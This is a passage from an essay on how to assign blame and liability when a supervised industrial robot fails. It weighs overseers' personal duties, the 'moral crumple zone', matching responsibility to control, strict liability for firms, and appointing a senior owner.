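Personal duties make sense for things an overseer can always do, such as staying at his post and reporting a fault honestly. Beyond that, they come close to writing into law the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a failure he had little control over. Personal duties would be fairer if the overseer could refuse, without losing his job, to run a robot whose surroundings he can't see.

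*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. If it doesn't, the organisation can reassign either the responsibility or the control. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such mismatches while engineers are still specifying a system. Experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures, but most participants were students and the method was not tested on a real industrial project.

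This is the fairest way to assign blame, but it has a loophole. A firm could give its supervisors so little control that they owe nothing, and arrange its contracts so that nobody else has control either. Strict liability closes the loophole, because the firm pays whether or not anyone was careless. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability so that firms can't avoid liability by pointing to an AI agent's autonomy. Matthias also seems to have moved towards holding firms to account. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

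Strict liability wouldn't have protected the supervisor, though, since a firm can pay the injured worker and dismiss the supervisor on the same day. Strict liability also leaves open how much of the cost the employer and the supplier should each bear.

A senior owner can do things that a supervisor can't, such as buying cameras or halving the number of robots per screen. But firms can appoint one without changing anything else, and People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026), a trade commentary, warns that naming an owner on an organisation chart achieves less than firms might think. An executive who doesn't understand the robots shouldn't take the blame for a particular swing, but she can fairly answer for whether somebody who did understand them had the power to refuse the update.

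Strict liability seems best for compensating the worker, while matching each person's duties to what they control seems best for deciding whom to discipline. Adding a senior executive as owner is worthwhile if her job is to find where responsibility and control don't match. On the door line, the supervisor would then have to explain what he did with his 17 seconds, and the executive would have to explain why the supervisor's display didn't show the rack.
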